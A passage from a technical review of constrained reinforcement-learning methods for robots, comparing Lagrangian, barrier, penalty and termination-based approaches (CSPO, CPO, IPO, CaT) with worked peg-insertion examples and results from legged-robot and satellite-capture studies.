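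A large multiplier can also make policy updates too big, so Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the correct λ by ten, so they also rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With this change, learning was nearly identical for reward scales that differed by a factor of 100.

Later results for PID control are mixed. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared it with the plain method on similar simulated tasks. The PID version earned a reward of about 2,800 on the HalfCheetah running task, against 1,840 for the plain method, but only 6.4 against 21.8 on the PointGoal navigation task. Poorly chosen coefficients may explain the second result, and the need to tune three of them is itself a drawback.

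### Reacting to the violation at once

CSPO, or constraint-sensitive policy optimization, keeps the usual multiplier but adds an immediate correction whenever the policy is over the limit. The penalty weight in force is

λ_eff = λ + α·max(0, g)/‖∇g‖²

where g is the estimated violation J_C − d. The gradient ∇g describes how strongly the cost responds to changes in the network's parameters, and ‖∇g‖ is its length. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation that the correction aims to remove. If g is 2 and α is 0.3, for example, the correction aims for a violation of 1.4.

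Dividing by the squared gradient gives the smallest parameter change that removes this share. A short step is enough where cost responds steeply, and a long one would overshoot, but the policy needs a larger one where the response is flat. The extra term is zero within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. In practice, the estimated gradient is noisy, so a program has to smooth and clip it.

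Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on five tasks with speed limits for moving robots and four navigation tasks with hazards to avoid. They report that CSPO had the best return within the limit on all four navigation tasks, though some margins were small. On PointGoal its return was 23.8, against 23.1 for APPO, which adds a similar correction without the gradient scaling, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. They also write that CSPO consistently achieved the best returns on the tasks with speed limits, but on HalfCheetah they report a return of about 2,010 for CSPO and 2,870 for FOCOPS, which also stayed within the limit.

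The evidence for faster recovery is stronger. On PointGoal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs (of 20,000 steps each) to return below the limit, compared with 7.1 for the plain Lagrangian method. On a four-legged robot called Ant, CSPO took 5.2 epochs and the Lagrangian method took 14.0. APPO was almost as fast as CSPO on several tasks and faster on three of the nine, so much of the gain probably comes from reacting immediately, whether or not the correction accounts for the gradient.

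None of these tasks limits contact force. Belouadah and colleagues warn that their gradient estimate may become noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when a peg breaks is both sparse and discontinuous.

### Trust regions, one-sided penalties and barriers

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017, controls the cost within each update. It estimates how small changes to the policy would alter return and cost, and looks for the change that adds the most return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. Because these estimates hold only near the current policy, a trust region restricts how much the policy's action probabilities may change. If the current policy averages 0.8 steps with force above 20 N and the limit is 1, the update may raise the estimated average by at most 0.2. A line search then shortens the step if necessary.

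This gives CPO a guarantee of staying near the limit at every update, which the Lagrangian method lacks. But the guarantee helps little if the policy starts far outside the limit, and it relies on approximations. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO ended with costs of 33.3 and 26.9 on two navigation tasks with a limit of 25. CPO also needs second-order derivatives. Kim and colleagues found that its computation time per update grew linearly with the number of constraints, which is a serious drawback for a robot with a dozen limits.

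Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) is a version of the one-sided penalty described earlier, adapted to PPO. It maximises

J(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d)

and estimates both terms from recorded data. If the fixed weight κ is above the correct multiplier, the best policy satisfies the constraint. If κ is too small, the policy continues to break the limit, and if it is very large, it magnifies errors in the estimated cost.

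Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) uses a logarithmic barrier instead:

J(π) + log(d − J_C(π))/t

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches d, and the setting t determines how close to the limit this becomes noticeable. The barrier pushes the policy back as a penalty weight of 1/(t(d − J_C)) would. In the peg example, with d = 1, the weights are:

| Average steps above 20 N | P3O, κ = 2 | IPO, t = 10 | IPO, t = 100 |
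|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2 | undefined | undefined |

The reward rises by 1 for every additional violating step, so the policy settles where the weight is also 1. With IPO, this happens at 0.9 violating steps for t = 10 and at 0.99 for t = 100. The barrier therefore always keeps the policy a margin below the limit, which slightly lowers the reward. P3O has no margin because its penalty starts only at the limit, so noise in the estimates can push the policy over the limit before the penalty pushes it back.

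The weakness of plain IPO, listed in the last row of the table, is that it needs a policy that already meets the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. A randomly initialised robot policy often doesn't meet it. Stooke and colleagues add that noisy cost estimates can cause the same problem later. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, which used the same barrier setting for every task, IPO ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks.

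### Eleven constraints on seven legged robots

Kim and colleagues made the barrier practical for walking robots in 2023. Their policies use no camera and follow a commanded speed and turning rate over hills, steps and stairs. Earlier work they cite used 6 to 14 reward terms for such tasks. Kim and colleagues kept three, which penalise squared error in following the command, squared joint torque, and abrupt changes in the joint targets.

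Everything else became one of eleven constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens: a joint leaving its permitted range of angle, speed or torque, a part other than the feet touching something, the body being too low or too tilted, and a foot touching the ground at the wrong moment in the gait. Four limit the averages of unwanted body motion, foot sliding, each foot's clearance and each foot's maximum height. The last requires the robot's left and right sides to move symmetrically.

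To start from a policy that breaks these limits, Kim and colleagues loosen each constraint at every update. The limit in force is

max(d, J_C + αd)

where J_C is the current policy's cost and α is 0.02. In the peg example, the fast insertion has a cost of 4 and d is 1, so the first limit is 4.02. The logarithm is defined and pushes the cost down. If the next policy has a cost of 3.9, the limit becomes 3.92, and this continues until the original limit applies.

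While the policy is breaking the original limit, the gap between its cost and the loosened limit is always αd. The barrier therefore acts like a fixed penalty with weight 1/(tαd), at least for small updates. With Kim and colleagues' settings of t = 100 and α = 0.02, this weight would be 0.5 in the peg example. That is below the correct multiplier of 1, so the policy would keep inserting the peg too fast. Kim and colleagues rescale their cost estimates, so the weight on their robots isn't 0.5, but the penalty should still be too weak if t or α is too large.

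The experimental results are consistent with this. With the limit on unwanted body motion set at 0.35, the standard settings gave 0.32. Raising α to 0.2 gave 0.44, and raising t to 1,000 gave 0.45. Lowering t to 10 reduced the motion to 0.24 but made command tracking worse. A very small α kept the robot within the limits but slowed early training, because each update could change the constrained values only slightly. Still, one pair of settings worked for all seven robots.

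Kim and colleagues also replaced the ten separate cost critics with a single network that has one output per cost. The separate critics had a million parameters and took 0.56 seconds per update, equal to 25% of the time spent on everything else. The shared network had 0.1 million parameters and took 0.23 seconds, or 10% of that time. Its predictions were slightly less accurate, with an error of 0.468 against 0.435, but the trained policy earned a similar reward. Ten smaller critics with the same total size as the shared network were slower and less accurate than it.

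The seven robots, six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas, weighed from 11 to 135 kg. Their policies all met every constraint in simulation. Kim and colleagues adjusted only one reward coefficient by hand, the weight on torque. Even after an automatic correction for mass, it varied by a factor of 30 between robots. They also changed some constraints to suit each robot's size, such as the required foot clearance, which was 5 cm on the smallest robots and 15 cm on Atlas. A designer can choose a foot clearance by looking at the robot, but choosing a torque weight that way is much harder.

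Kim and colleagues enforced the constraints on a teacher policy, which had access to the simulator's friction and terrain data. A second policy, the student, then learned to imitate the teacher from sensor readings alone. The student has no constraints, so how well it stays within the limits depends on how well it copies the teacher, which made the tests on real robots important. Students controlled two of the robots on stairs, loose planks and slippery ground, and one climbed a slope of about 32° at 1 metre per second.

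Against P3O, the barrier gave a better reward and more room below the limits:

| Measure | Barrier | P3O |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (higher is better) | −0.242 | −0.271 |
| Torque measure | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| Terrain score (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.781 |
| Joint-angle cost, limit 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Foot sliding, limit 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

The differences in torque and terrain score are smaller than the variation Kim and colleagues report for each method. The constraint costs fit the theory better, since P3O settled at several limits while the barrier method kept a margin.

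They also compared constraints with a reward of twelve terms, tuned by hand on a robot called Raibo. They then used both approaches to train Anymal C, which is twice as heavy, adjusting only for mass. The constrained policy followed commands about as well as on Raibo. The reward-only policy followed them poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions, because several penalties had a different size on the new robot.

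On Raibo itself, the hand-tuned reward gave a lower tracking error than the constrained design, 0.359 against 0.498. Kim and colleagues traced this to the shape of the tracking term. When they used an exponential term like the one in the hand-tuned reward, their error fell to 0.367 at a similar torque. Constraints therefore helped the design transfer to another robot but did not make Raibo walk better.

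In a smaller demonstration, Kim and colleagues compared the work of tuning constraints and penalties. They started with a robot that touched the ground with its body, slid its feet and used the wrong gait. They fixed all three problems by adding three constraints over three training runs, whereas doing the same with penalties took nine runs. The final penalised policy slid its feet at 0.12 m/s, against 0.09 m/s for the constrained one. However, they changed the penalties one at a time, in steps of up to a factor of 100, and someone tuning several at once might have needed fewer runs.

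In 2023 they believed that eleven was the most constraints anyone had used in this kind of training. A year later, Chane-Sane and colleagues handled more than 60 limits by cutting future reward instead of using a barrier. The 2026 space-robot studies used the same method.

### Task success as the constraint

Most constrained methods maximise performance subject to a safety limit. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, reversed this. They required a minimum level of task success and minimised effort:

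minimise E[total cost] subject to E[total reward] ≥ R

where R is the required return. This suits tasks for which "good enough" is easy to define. A designer can ask a robot to walk at 0.5 metres per second with as little power as possible, without deciding how many watts an extra centimetre per second is worth.

An untrained robot cannot walk, so it violates the success constraint from the start. A Lagrangian method can cope with this. Bohez and colleagues start the multiplier at its maximum, so that the robot learns to succeed first and to reduce effort later. They also make the weights on success and effort add up to 1, so that a large multiplier does not destabilise the updates.

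In a simulated humanoid standing task, this reduced the control penalty to 5.6, from 27.5 with the benchmark's own reward, which includes a fixed bonus for low effort. Task reward was almost the same. In the walking task, the robot saved effort partly by slowing down, and its average task reward fell from 0.957 to 0.869, slightly below the required 0.9. The shortfall came from the start of the episode; the average over the second half was 0.903.

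A second experiment used a detailed simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. At a target of 0.5 m/s, the constrained policy exceeded the target by 0.05 m/s on average and used 143 watts. Among the policies trained with a fixed penalty, the one closest to the target exceeded it by 0.13 m/s and used 251 watts. A larger penalty made the robot stand still. At a target of 0.1 m/s, however, one policy trained with a fixed penalty tracked the speed as well as the constrained policy and used 104 watts instead of 127.

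Bohez and colleagues also used a neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. With one multiplier for the whole task, the robot alternated between walking too slowly and too fast during training, much as λ oscillates in the peg example. Its speed stayed closer to the target when each state had its own multiplier. This version is stricter because it requires enough expected future reward from every state the robot visits, not just on average over the whole task. However, faster steps soon after a slow one can still make up for it.

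In a test of the method, a real robot arm had to move a cube towards a target while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. Obstacles blocked part of the camera's view. The policy improved only visibility for the first 200 training steps, then learned to reach. The finished policy followed the edge of an obstacle and turned the arm's wrist to keep the cube facing the camera. Requiring 95% visibility on average would still allow the cube to be out of view for 1.5 seconds in a 30-second episode.

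### Tasks written only as constraints

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and set the reward to zero. They describe the whole task as inequalities and let the Lagrangian method weight them. Training then maximises

λ₁G₁ + λ₂G₂ + …

where each G is an expected discounted total that must not be negative. This looks like an ordinary weighted reward, except that training sets the weights.

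The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescoping legs with wheels at the ends, and it has to stand up from a random pose. The constraints require it to finish with its body level and each of 12 joints within 0.001 radians or metres of its target. During the movement, it must not fall, touch the floor with its body or swing a hip faster than 2 radians per second. The joint targets apply only at the last step, so the robot can get up in different ways.

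Ishihara and colleagues also tried five hand-written rewards. From the two starting poses they show, the best of these reached a pose score of 0.75 out of 1, and the constrained policy reached 0.93. They do not claim that no reward could solve the task. The full constrained policy later stood up on the real robot from all 19 starting poses they tried.

The learning algorithm also mattered. A Lagrangian version of PPO failed to learn the task, and it failed to balance a simple pendulum when the constraint applied only to the last step. Ishihara and colleagues succeeded with an algorithm that learns from stored experience and predicts the distribution of possible returns. They expected this algorithm to cope better with changing multipliers.

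Not all of the limits held. The permitted probability of body contact was zero, but the policy trained with all the constraints touched the floor 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a policy trained without the contact constraint. Adding that constraint alone reduced contact to 0.1%, so the other constraints apparently interfered with it.

When a task is defined only by constraints, training also doesn't push the robot to do better than required. If every constraint holds with room to spare, the multipliers fall to zero and the training objective no longer distinguishes between acceptable policies. The method suits a peg task such as "insert within four seconds, below 20 N." Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit "insert as fast as possible," and suggest combining constraints with a reward for such tasks.

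### Zero limits, caution and single steps

A limit of zero is especially troublesome for the Lagrangian method because a cost that counts violations cannot be negative. J_C − d is then never below zero, so the multiplier can never fall, and one accidental violation late in training raises it permanently. Consistent with this, Ishihara and colleagues saw the weights on body contact and leg swing rise gradually through training. A small positive limit lets the multiplier fall again but also permits some violations.

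In the earlier example of a policy that had not yet learned to insert gently, any penalty weight above 0.15 made touching the rim worse than avoiding it. A multiplier that starts at zero lets the robot practise contact before the penalty becomes large. The multiplier may later overshoot and drive the robot away from the rim. If the limit is positive, the multiplier then decays and contact becomes worthwhile again, but if the limit is zero, it stays high and the robot may never return to the rim.

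Starting the multiplier too high can keep a policy overcautious for longer. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, a large initial value made the plain Lagrangian method too conservative, while a small one could lead to long periods of violation. CSPO was less sensitive, but a starting value of 0.1 still left part of its permitted cost unused and lowered its return. On a hopping robot, however, CSPO used only 7 of the 25 units of cost allowed and still had the best return of the methods that kept to the limit.

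Even when training converges perfectly, it controls only the average, so the policy from the damped peg example may still insert the peg fast in one attempt out of four. Bohez and colleagues reduce this problem by using a multiplier for each state, but they still constrain an expected value. A part that would break under a single excessive force therefore needs an additional safeguard.

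## Cutting off future reward when a limit is broken

Ending the episode whenever the robot breaks a limit can discourage violations, because the policy loses all the reward it would still have earned. This method needs no penalty weight, multiplier or second critic. Many training setups for walking robots already use it for falls, ending the episode when the robot's body or knees touch the ground.

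Chane-Sane and colleagues build on work by Sun and colleagues (2022), who made this a general method called the early-terminated Markov decision process. After any violation, all later reward counts as zero, whether or not the simulator resets the robot. Sun and colleagues showed that the learned policy satisfies the constraints if the smallest possible reward is high enough, which a designer can ensure by adding a constant to every reward.

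### Why plain termination stalls learning

The method fails when there are many limits. If an untrained robot stays within each of 60 limits on 95% of steps, and violations are independent, it stays within all 60 on only 4.6% of steps. Its return is then close to zero whatever it does, which leaves almost no difference in return to learn from.

Plain termination also treats all violations alike. A contact of 21 N and one of 200 N both remove all future reward, so no update favours the gentler one. Nothing the robot does after breaking a limit changes the return, so it can't learn how to recover.

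### Removing a share of the future

Constraints as Terminations (CaT), which Chane-Sane and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes only a share of the future reward. The share at step t is the termination probability δ_t, a number between 0 and 1 that is zero when the robot meets every limit. Training maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ · (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δ_t) · r_t ]

The product is the probability that reward has continued up to step t. The program doesn't need to decide at random whether to cut off the reward, because multiplying the reward by this probability gives the same average. The simulated robot also carries on after a violation, so the training data include attempts to recover.

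Small violations sharply reduce the return when they are repeated. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, its return is 100. A single violation with δ = 0.05 at the start reduces this to 95, while the same violation on every step reduces it to 16.

For each limit i, let cᵢ⁺ be the amount by which the robot exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. The termination probability is

δ = largest over i of pᵢ · min(1, cᵢ⁺/mᵢ)

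Here pᵢ is the maximum termination probability for that limit, which the designer chooses, and mᵢ is a running scale that the program updates after each batch of experience:

mᵢ ← τ·mᵢ + (1 − τ)·(largest violation of limit i in the batch)

The setting τ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the scale changes. Chane-Sane and colleagues found that training was slightly less stable when they used each batch's largest violation directly.

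Suppose the peg's contact force is 26 N, the limit is 20 N, the scale is 30 N and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 6/30 = 0.05. Later in training, when the worst violations have shrunk and the scale is 10 N, the same force gives δ = 0.15. So δ for a given violation rises as the policy improves, without the designer having to schedule the increase.

Dividing by the scale also lets the program compare violations measured in newtons with those measured in radians. Because δ takes the largest value and not the sum, a designer can add limits without making their combined effect too large. The drawback is that smaller violations can have no effect. If a sliding foot already gives δ = 0.2, an excessive force that would give 0.15 on its own doesn't change δ.

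A violation removes a fraction δ of the remaining reward, including the current step's. Doubling every reward therefore doesn't change the trade-off between reward and violations, whereas a fixed penalty weight would have to double too. But the loss is small when little reward remains. In a 150-step attempt that earns 1 per step, a violation with δ = 0.25 removes about 19 at the start and 2.4 with ten steps left. This matters for insertion, where contact comes late. Estimating the reward beyond a time limit during training reduces the problem, but doesn't help when success ends the episode.

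### What changes in PPO

CaT needs three additions to PPO, between collecting the data and updating the policy:

1. Compute δ for every recorded step.
2. Multiply each reward by 1 − δ.
3. Store δ in place of the flag that marks the end of an episode.

The flag is normally 0 or 1, and PPO uses it to decide whether to count the value of the next state. With δ in its place, PPO counts a fraction 1 − δ of that value. The advantage in the earlier example was 0.2 + 0.99 × 5.3 − 5.0, or about 0.45. If the action also breaks a limit with δ = 0.1, the advantage becomes 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.99 × 5.3) − 5.0, or about −0.10, so PPO makes the action less likely.

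The library only needs to be changed to accept fractional flags. The paper's algorithm listing correctly multiplies rewards by 1 − δ, but the accompanying text says to multiply by δ, which would reward violations.

### Tests on a small four-legged robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested CaT on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints and fairly weak motors. The hard constraints, with p = 1, prohibited collisions of the body or knees and foot forces above 50 N. The other constraints, including a torque limit of 3 newton-metres per joint, were soft, with p rising from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore early on.

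They first trained policies to walk on flat ground in simulation, with four random seeds per method, and measured how much of the time any joint exceeded the torque limit:

| Method | Return | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 ± 5.8 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 ± 49.5 | 8% ± 1% |
| Termination on any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with p = 1 for every limit | 0 | – |

The last row shows that grading violations by size isn't enough on its own. Suppose an untrained robot's worst violation at each step is half its scale. With p = 1, δ is 0.5 and a thousandth of the reward remains after ten steps. With p = 0.05, δ is 0.025 and 78% remains, which leaves the policy some reward to learn from.

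The comparison with N-P3O is less conclusive. N-P3O is the team's own version of P3O, the one-sided penalty method, with techniques from Kim and colleagues and others. It struggled to converge with all the constraints, so the team used rewards instead of constraints for how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground. Both methods trained for 2,000 rounds, which took CaT about an hour on one graphics processor. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that CaT learns faster. If so, longer training might narrow the gap.

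They then ran the real robot with policies trained on rough terrain. It climbed stairs head-on and sideways, walked up a slope and climbed a 24 cm platform, which was about as high as its body. A motion-capture system tracked its position so that the program could look up the height of the ground around it. Each version had 160 attempts, ten per obstacle for each of four training seeds. The version that received a reward for following the commanded speed succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

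Another version treated following the commanded speed as a constraint. Success rose to 90.6%, but torque violations also rose, to 1.7%. The difference came mostly from the sideways stairs, which the first version often did not attempt. Not attempting them breaks the speed constraint, so the second version had a stronger incentive to climb. The rule that only the worst violation counts may also have contributed, because a robot that is already too slow loses no more reward by slightly exceeding its torque limit.

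The robot also had style limits, such as keeping its body level, that normally applied only on flat ground. When these limits applied everywhere, success fell to 34.4% and torque violations rose to 3.7%. A robot can't climb a platform with its body level, so the style limits conflicted with the task.

### Later uses

In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained the same robot to climb, leap and crawl using a depth camera. They first used CaT and PPO to train a policy that received the exact terrain shape from the simulator. They then trained a second policy from camera images, using both its own experience and recordings of the first. CaT stayed active in this second stage, whereas Kim and colleagues' student policy only imitated its constrained teacher. The real robot climbed obstacles 1.5 times its own height. The team credits constraints, rather than penalties, with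 making the transfer from simulation safe.

Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) used CaT in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* to limit the force of the feet on the ground. A simulator can directly cap a motor's torque but not a ground force, which results from the motion. Their low-level policy learns to imitate recorded motions, including those of a real dog, and a second policy chooses among the motions to reach a target. They report that constraining the low-level policy is enough to keep the combined system within the limit. They tested the system on Solo-12 in simulation and on hardware, and on the H1 humanoid in simulation only.

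### Negative returns reward violations

CaT encourages violations instead of discouraging them when future reward is negative, much as an always-negative reward can encourage a policy to break the peg early. If the remaining return is −63.4, a violation with δ = 0.25 changes it to −47.5, so the policy gains about 16 by breaking the limit.

Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative, and note that a designer can ensure this for any reward with a lower bound. The reward in *SoloParkour*, as written, doesn't meet this condition. It is the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed, so it is negative when the robot moves backwards.

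Adding a constant to every reward fixes the sign but also changes how strict the constraints are. Suppose a careful policy earns 0.5 per step with δ = 0, and a fast one earns 1 per step with δ = 0.005 throughout. With γ = 0.99, their returns are 50 and 67, so training favors the fast policy. Adding 1 to every reward raises the returns to 150 and 133, so training favors the careful one. In ordinary training with episodes of fixed length, the same constant would not change the ranking. Under CaT, it implicitly increases the weight on safety, because a violation also forfeits part of the constant reward.

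### Violations shrink penalties too

The same problem can occur on individual steps even when the overall return is positive, because δ shrinks penalties along with the rest of the reward. For example, a step worth 1 − 2 = −1 becomes −0.5 at δ = 0.5.

In the lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this with the bounded, non-negative rewards described earlier. They also write that these rewards preserve how the regularizers rank policies, but this is only partly true. In their reward, cutting leg power from 450 to 225 watts raises the power term from 0.37 to 0.61 before weighting, a gain of 0.24, but during a violation with δ = 0.5 the gain is only 0.12. The robot therefore still has less reason to save power while it is breaking a limit, just as it would with a penalty. However, it can no longer gain from the violation itself. The team argued for the rule mathematically and did not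 train a policy with penalties for comparison.

They did test what the constraints contribute. They trained four policies and ran each on 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds on easy, rough ground. The table gives the percentage of time above each soft limit:

| Limit | All constraints | No soft constraints | No walking-speed limit | No joint-deviation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque, 35 N·m | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
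| Joint speed, 30 rad/s | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking speed, 0.25 m/s | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Joint deviation, 0.4 rad | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Stumbling | 0 | 3.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Foot sliding, 0.2 m/s | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |

Constraints had a large effect on torque and posture and a smaller one on foot sliding. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the constraints act fairly independently, so a designer can add or remove one without retuning the rest. The last column mostly supports this, but removing only the joint-deviation limit led to more deviation (52.91%) than removing all the soft limits (38.60%). With the other limits still in place, the robot probably adopted unusual postures to reduce torque or speed.

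The trained policy still walked too fast 11.58% of the time. The team attributes this to the task, because a robot walking at 0.25 m/s covers 2.5 m in ten seconds, and that is the greatest forward distance to a target. However, most targets are nearer, and the robot can stop short of a target and reach with its arm. A simpler explanation, which applies to every target, is that the policy gets most of its tracking reward only after it arrives, so it can lose less reward by slightly exceeding a soft limit than by arriving late.

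### One scale for two phases

The running scale causes a third problem in tasks with distinct phases. In the satellite study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues wanted the spacecraft to drift at no more than 0.01 m/s while its arms pressed on the debris. But it has to approach the debris at about 0.1 m/s. If a single limit of 0.01 m/s applies throughout, the approach exceeds it by 0.09 m/s in every batch, and the running scale settles near that value. When the spacecraft later drifts 0.01 m/s too fast during the capture, the termination probability with p = 0.25 is only

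δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.03

The approach has diluted the constraint in the phase that needs it. To fix this, the team split it in two. A loose limit of 0.08 m/s always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 m/s applies only while an arm touches the debris. The tight limit has its own scale, which now reflects only violations during contact and settles near 0.01. With p = 0.5, the same drift gives

δ = 0.5 × 0.01/0.01 = 0.5

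This is about 18 times as much pressure. Doubling p accounts for a factor of two, and splitting the constraint for the remaining factor of about nine.

The tight limit switches on abruptly, whereas the gates on this policy's rewards open gradually. With a gate that was 10% open during the approach, the excess of 0.09 m/s would count as 0.009 m/s, nearly as large as the drift during capture, and would raise the scale again.

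Limits on the debris's own motion also apply only during contact. Before that, the spacecraft can't slow the tumbling, so a constraint would reduce its reward for something outside its control. If such a constraint held δ at 0.25, less than a millionth of the reward would remain after the first second, at 50 steps a second. But touching debris that is still tumbling immediately breaks these limits, so a policy might learn to keep its distance. Training begins with stationary debris, which probably helps the policy learn that contact is worthwhile.

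The final policy brought the debris to rest in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. In the five failures, it kept its grip but the debris was still turning slowly. The contact force exceeded its 20 N limit on 0.27% of steps, or about four of the 1,500 steps in an episode. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues attribute these violations to the disks' first contact with the debris.

An average of four steps doesn't measure how many captures involved excessive force. The peak force per arm in successful trials averaged 14.6 N, with a standard deviation of 4.3 N. If the peaks follow a bell curve, roughly one in ten exceeded 20 N. The success test covers only the final second of each trial, so a capture can pass despite excessive force earlier. The 99.5% success rate would therefore be misleading for a part that breaks at 20 N.

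To test the split, the team retrained the policy with a single speed constraint for each kind of motion, whose limit switched from loose to tight on contact. They did this with and without the gates on the reward and the arm commands:

| Speed constraint | Success with both gates | Success with neither gate |
|---|---|---|
| Split into two | 99.5% | 54.6% |
| Single, with switching limit | 23.8% | 36.9% |

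With both gates and the single constraint, the policy completed the approach and gripped the debris in every trial, but it rarely brought everything to rest, which is the kind of failure that dilution would cause. Even in its successful trials, the spacecraft still turned at 0.0149 radians per second on average, compared with 0.0040 for the full design.

The arithmetic above doesn't fully explain the size of the drop. With a switching limit, an approach at 0.1 m/s exceeds the limit by 0.02 m/s rather than 0.09. The drift during capture would then give δ = 0.125 with p = 0.25, which is four times the diluted value. Faster movements during exploration may have raised the scale further, since only the worst of the 98,304 steps in each batch counts. It is also odd that removing the gates improved the single-constraint policy from 23.8% to 36.9%. Luck in training may account for part of the difference,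 as in the earlier test of the gates. A drop of 76 percentage points is still good evidence that the split helped.

### Whether "hard" is the right word

All three studies by these two teams call a constraint hard when p = 1. In the lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues write that any violation of such a constraint removes all later reward. Their formula does this only if the violation is at least as large as the running scale. With a force limit of 150 N and a scale of 60 N, a foot that lands with 165 N exceeds the limit by 15 N, so δ = 15/60 = 0.25, the same value as for the worst violation of a soft limit.

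The scale shrinks once violations become rare. With τ = 0.95, the value in the satellite study, the scale falls to a tenth of its earlier size after 45 batches without a violation. In this example it would then be 6 N, and the same landing would give δ = 1. A hard constraint is therefore lenient while violations are common and becomes strict later.

Even with δ = 1, a policy can accept some risk of violation in exchange for more reward. Suppose a faster way of inserting the peg earns 2% more reward but carries a 1% chance of exceeding 20 N at the start and losing all of it. Its expected return is 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098 times that of the gentle insertion, so training favors it. The lunar study's claim that a hard constraint admits no trade-off holds only if the policy can avoid violations with certainty. Otherwise, a hard constraint in CaT penalizes violations heavily, but a large enough gain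 in performance can outweigh the penalty.

In practice, losing future reward has often been a large enough penalty to keep robots within their limits. In the lunar study, none of the 5,000 episodes with the full set of constraints involved a fall, contact by any part other than the feet, or a foot force above 150 N. In the satellite study, the only constraint with p = 1 prohibits the debris from hitting the spacecraft's body, and this never happened in 1,000 trials. With 95% confidence, the failure rates under those conditions are below 0.06% and 0.3% per episode, respectively. But neither team trained a policy without its hard constraints, so the experiments don't show how many of these accidents the constraints prevented.

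The evidence for hard constraints comes from simulation. On the real Solo-12, Chane-Sane and colleagues reported violation rates only for torque, which was a soft constraint. The force limit in the satellite study was nearly a hard constraint, with p = 0.90, and the policy still exceeded it.

δ has no effect after training. The finished controller doesn't check whether contact force exceeds 20 N and intervene, so the limits hold only as far as the learned behaviour carries over to new conditions. In the satellite study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested this with debris that tumbled up to 2.6 times as fast as in training. Success fell to 79.8%, and the spacecraft exceeded its tight limit on rotation in 38% of steps, up from 3%. Contact force exceeded 20 N in only 0.45% of steps, and there were still no collisions. The team describes the method's reliability as high but not certified, and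 says it gives no worst-case guarantee.

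## Limits built into the actions or the controller

The satellite-capture policy earns reward for reducing its distance to the debris. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues foresaw that, instead of flying the spacecraft closer, the policy could earn this reward by reaching out, grabbing the debris and pulling it in, because the spacecraft has a mass of 150 kg and the debris as little as 15 kg.

To close the gap at 0.1 m/s, the thrusters would have to give the spacecraft 15 newton-seconds of momentum. The arms would need only about 1.4, because they would mostly move the light debris. Pulling with the arms would raise the closing reward, but the debris would drift towards the spacecraft without a proper grasp. A 20 N force limit would not prevent this, because a 10 N pull would close half a metre in about 1.2 seconds.

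A penalty could discourage this grab-and-pull exploit, but a policy that explores at random may find it first and never move on. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore take the exploit out of the available actions. At every step, the program computes a gate from the distance d in metres:

g = 1/(1 + exp((d − 0.55)/0.03))

Each arm joint's new target is its measured angle plus g × 0.01 radians × the policy's output, where g is a gate that depends on distance and is only 0.007 at 0.70 m. The reward for following the debris's faces uses the same gate, so the arms become free to move just as that reward appears.

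The gate keeps the arms almost still at a distance, as long as the network's outputs are bounded. It never reaches zero, so a large enough output, such as 29 at 0.65 m, would cancel its effect. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe clipping the thruster commands to a fixed range, and a designer who copies the gate should clip the arm commands too. Below 0.55 m the arms can pull again, but by then the closing reward is at 85% of its maximum.

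The team also retrained the policy with only the arm gate removed, which completes the earlier comparison:

| Gates in use | Success | Grasps lost | Propulsion effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and arm commands | 99.5% | 0% | 0.045 m/s |
| Reward only | 97.3% | 0% | 0.189 m/s |
| Arm commands only | 92.1% | 0% | 0.727 m/s |
| Neither | 54.6% | 10.8% | 0.707 m/s |

Either gate alone makes capture fairly reliable. But the team did not count how often any policy pulled the debris in, so the table doesn't show that this exploit caused the failures. Removing the arm gate quadrupled the propulsion effort, whereas pulling the debris in should save propellant unless the thrusters then have to correct the disturbance it causes.

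### Correcting an action before the robot executes it

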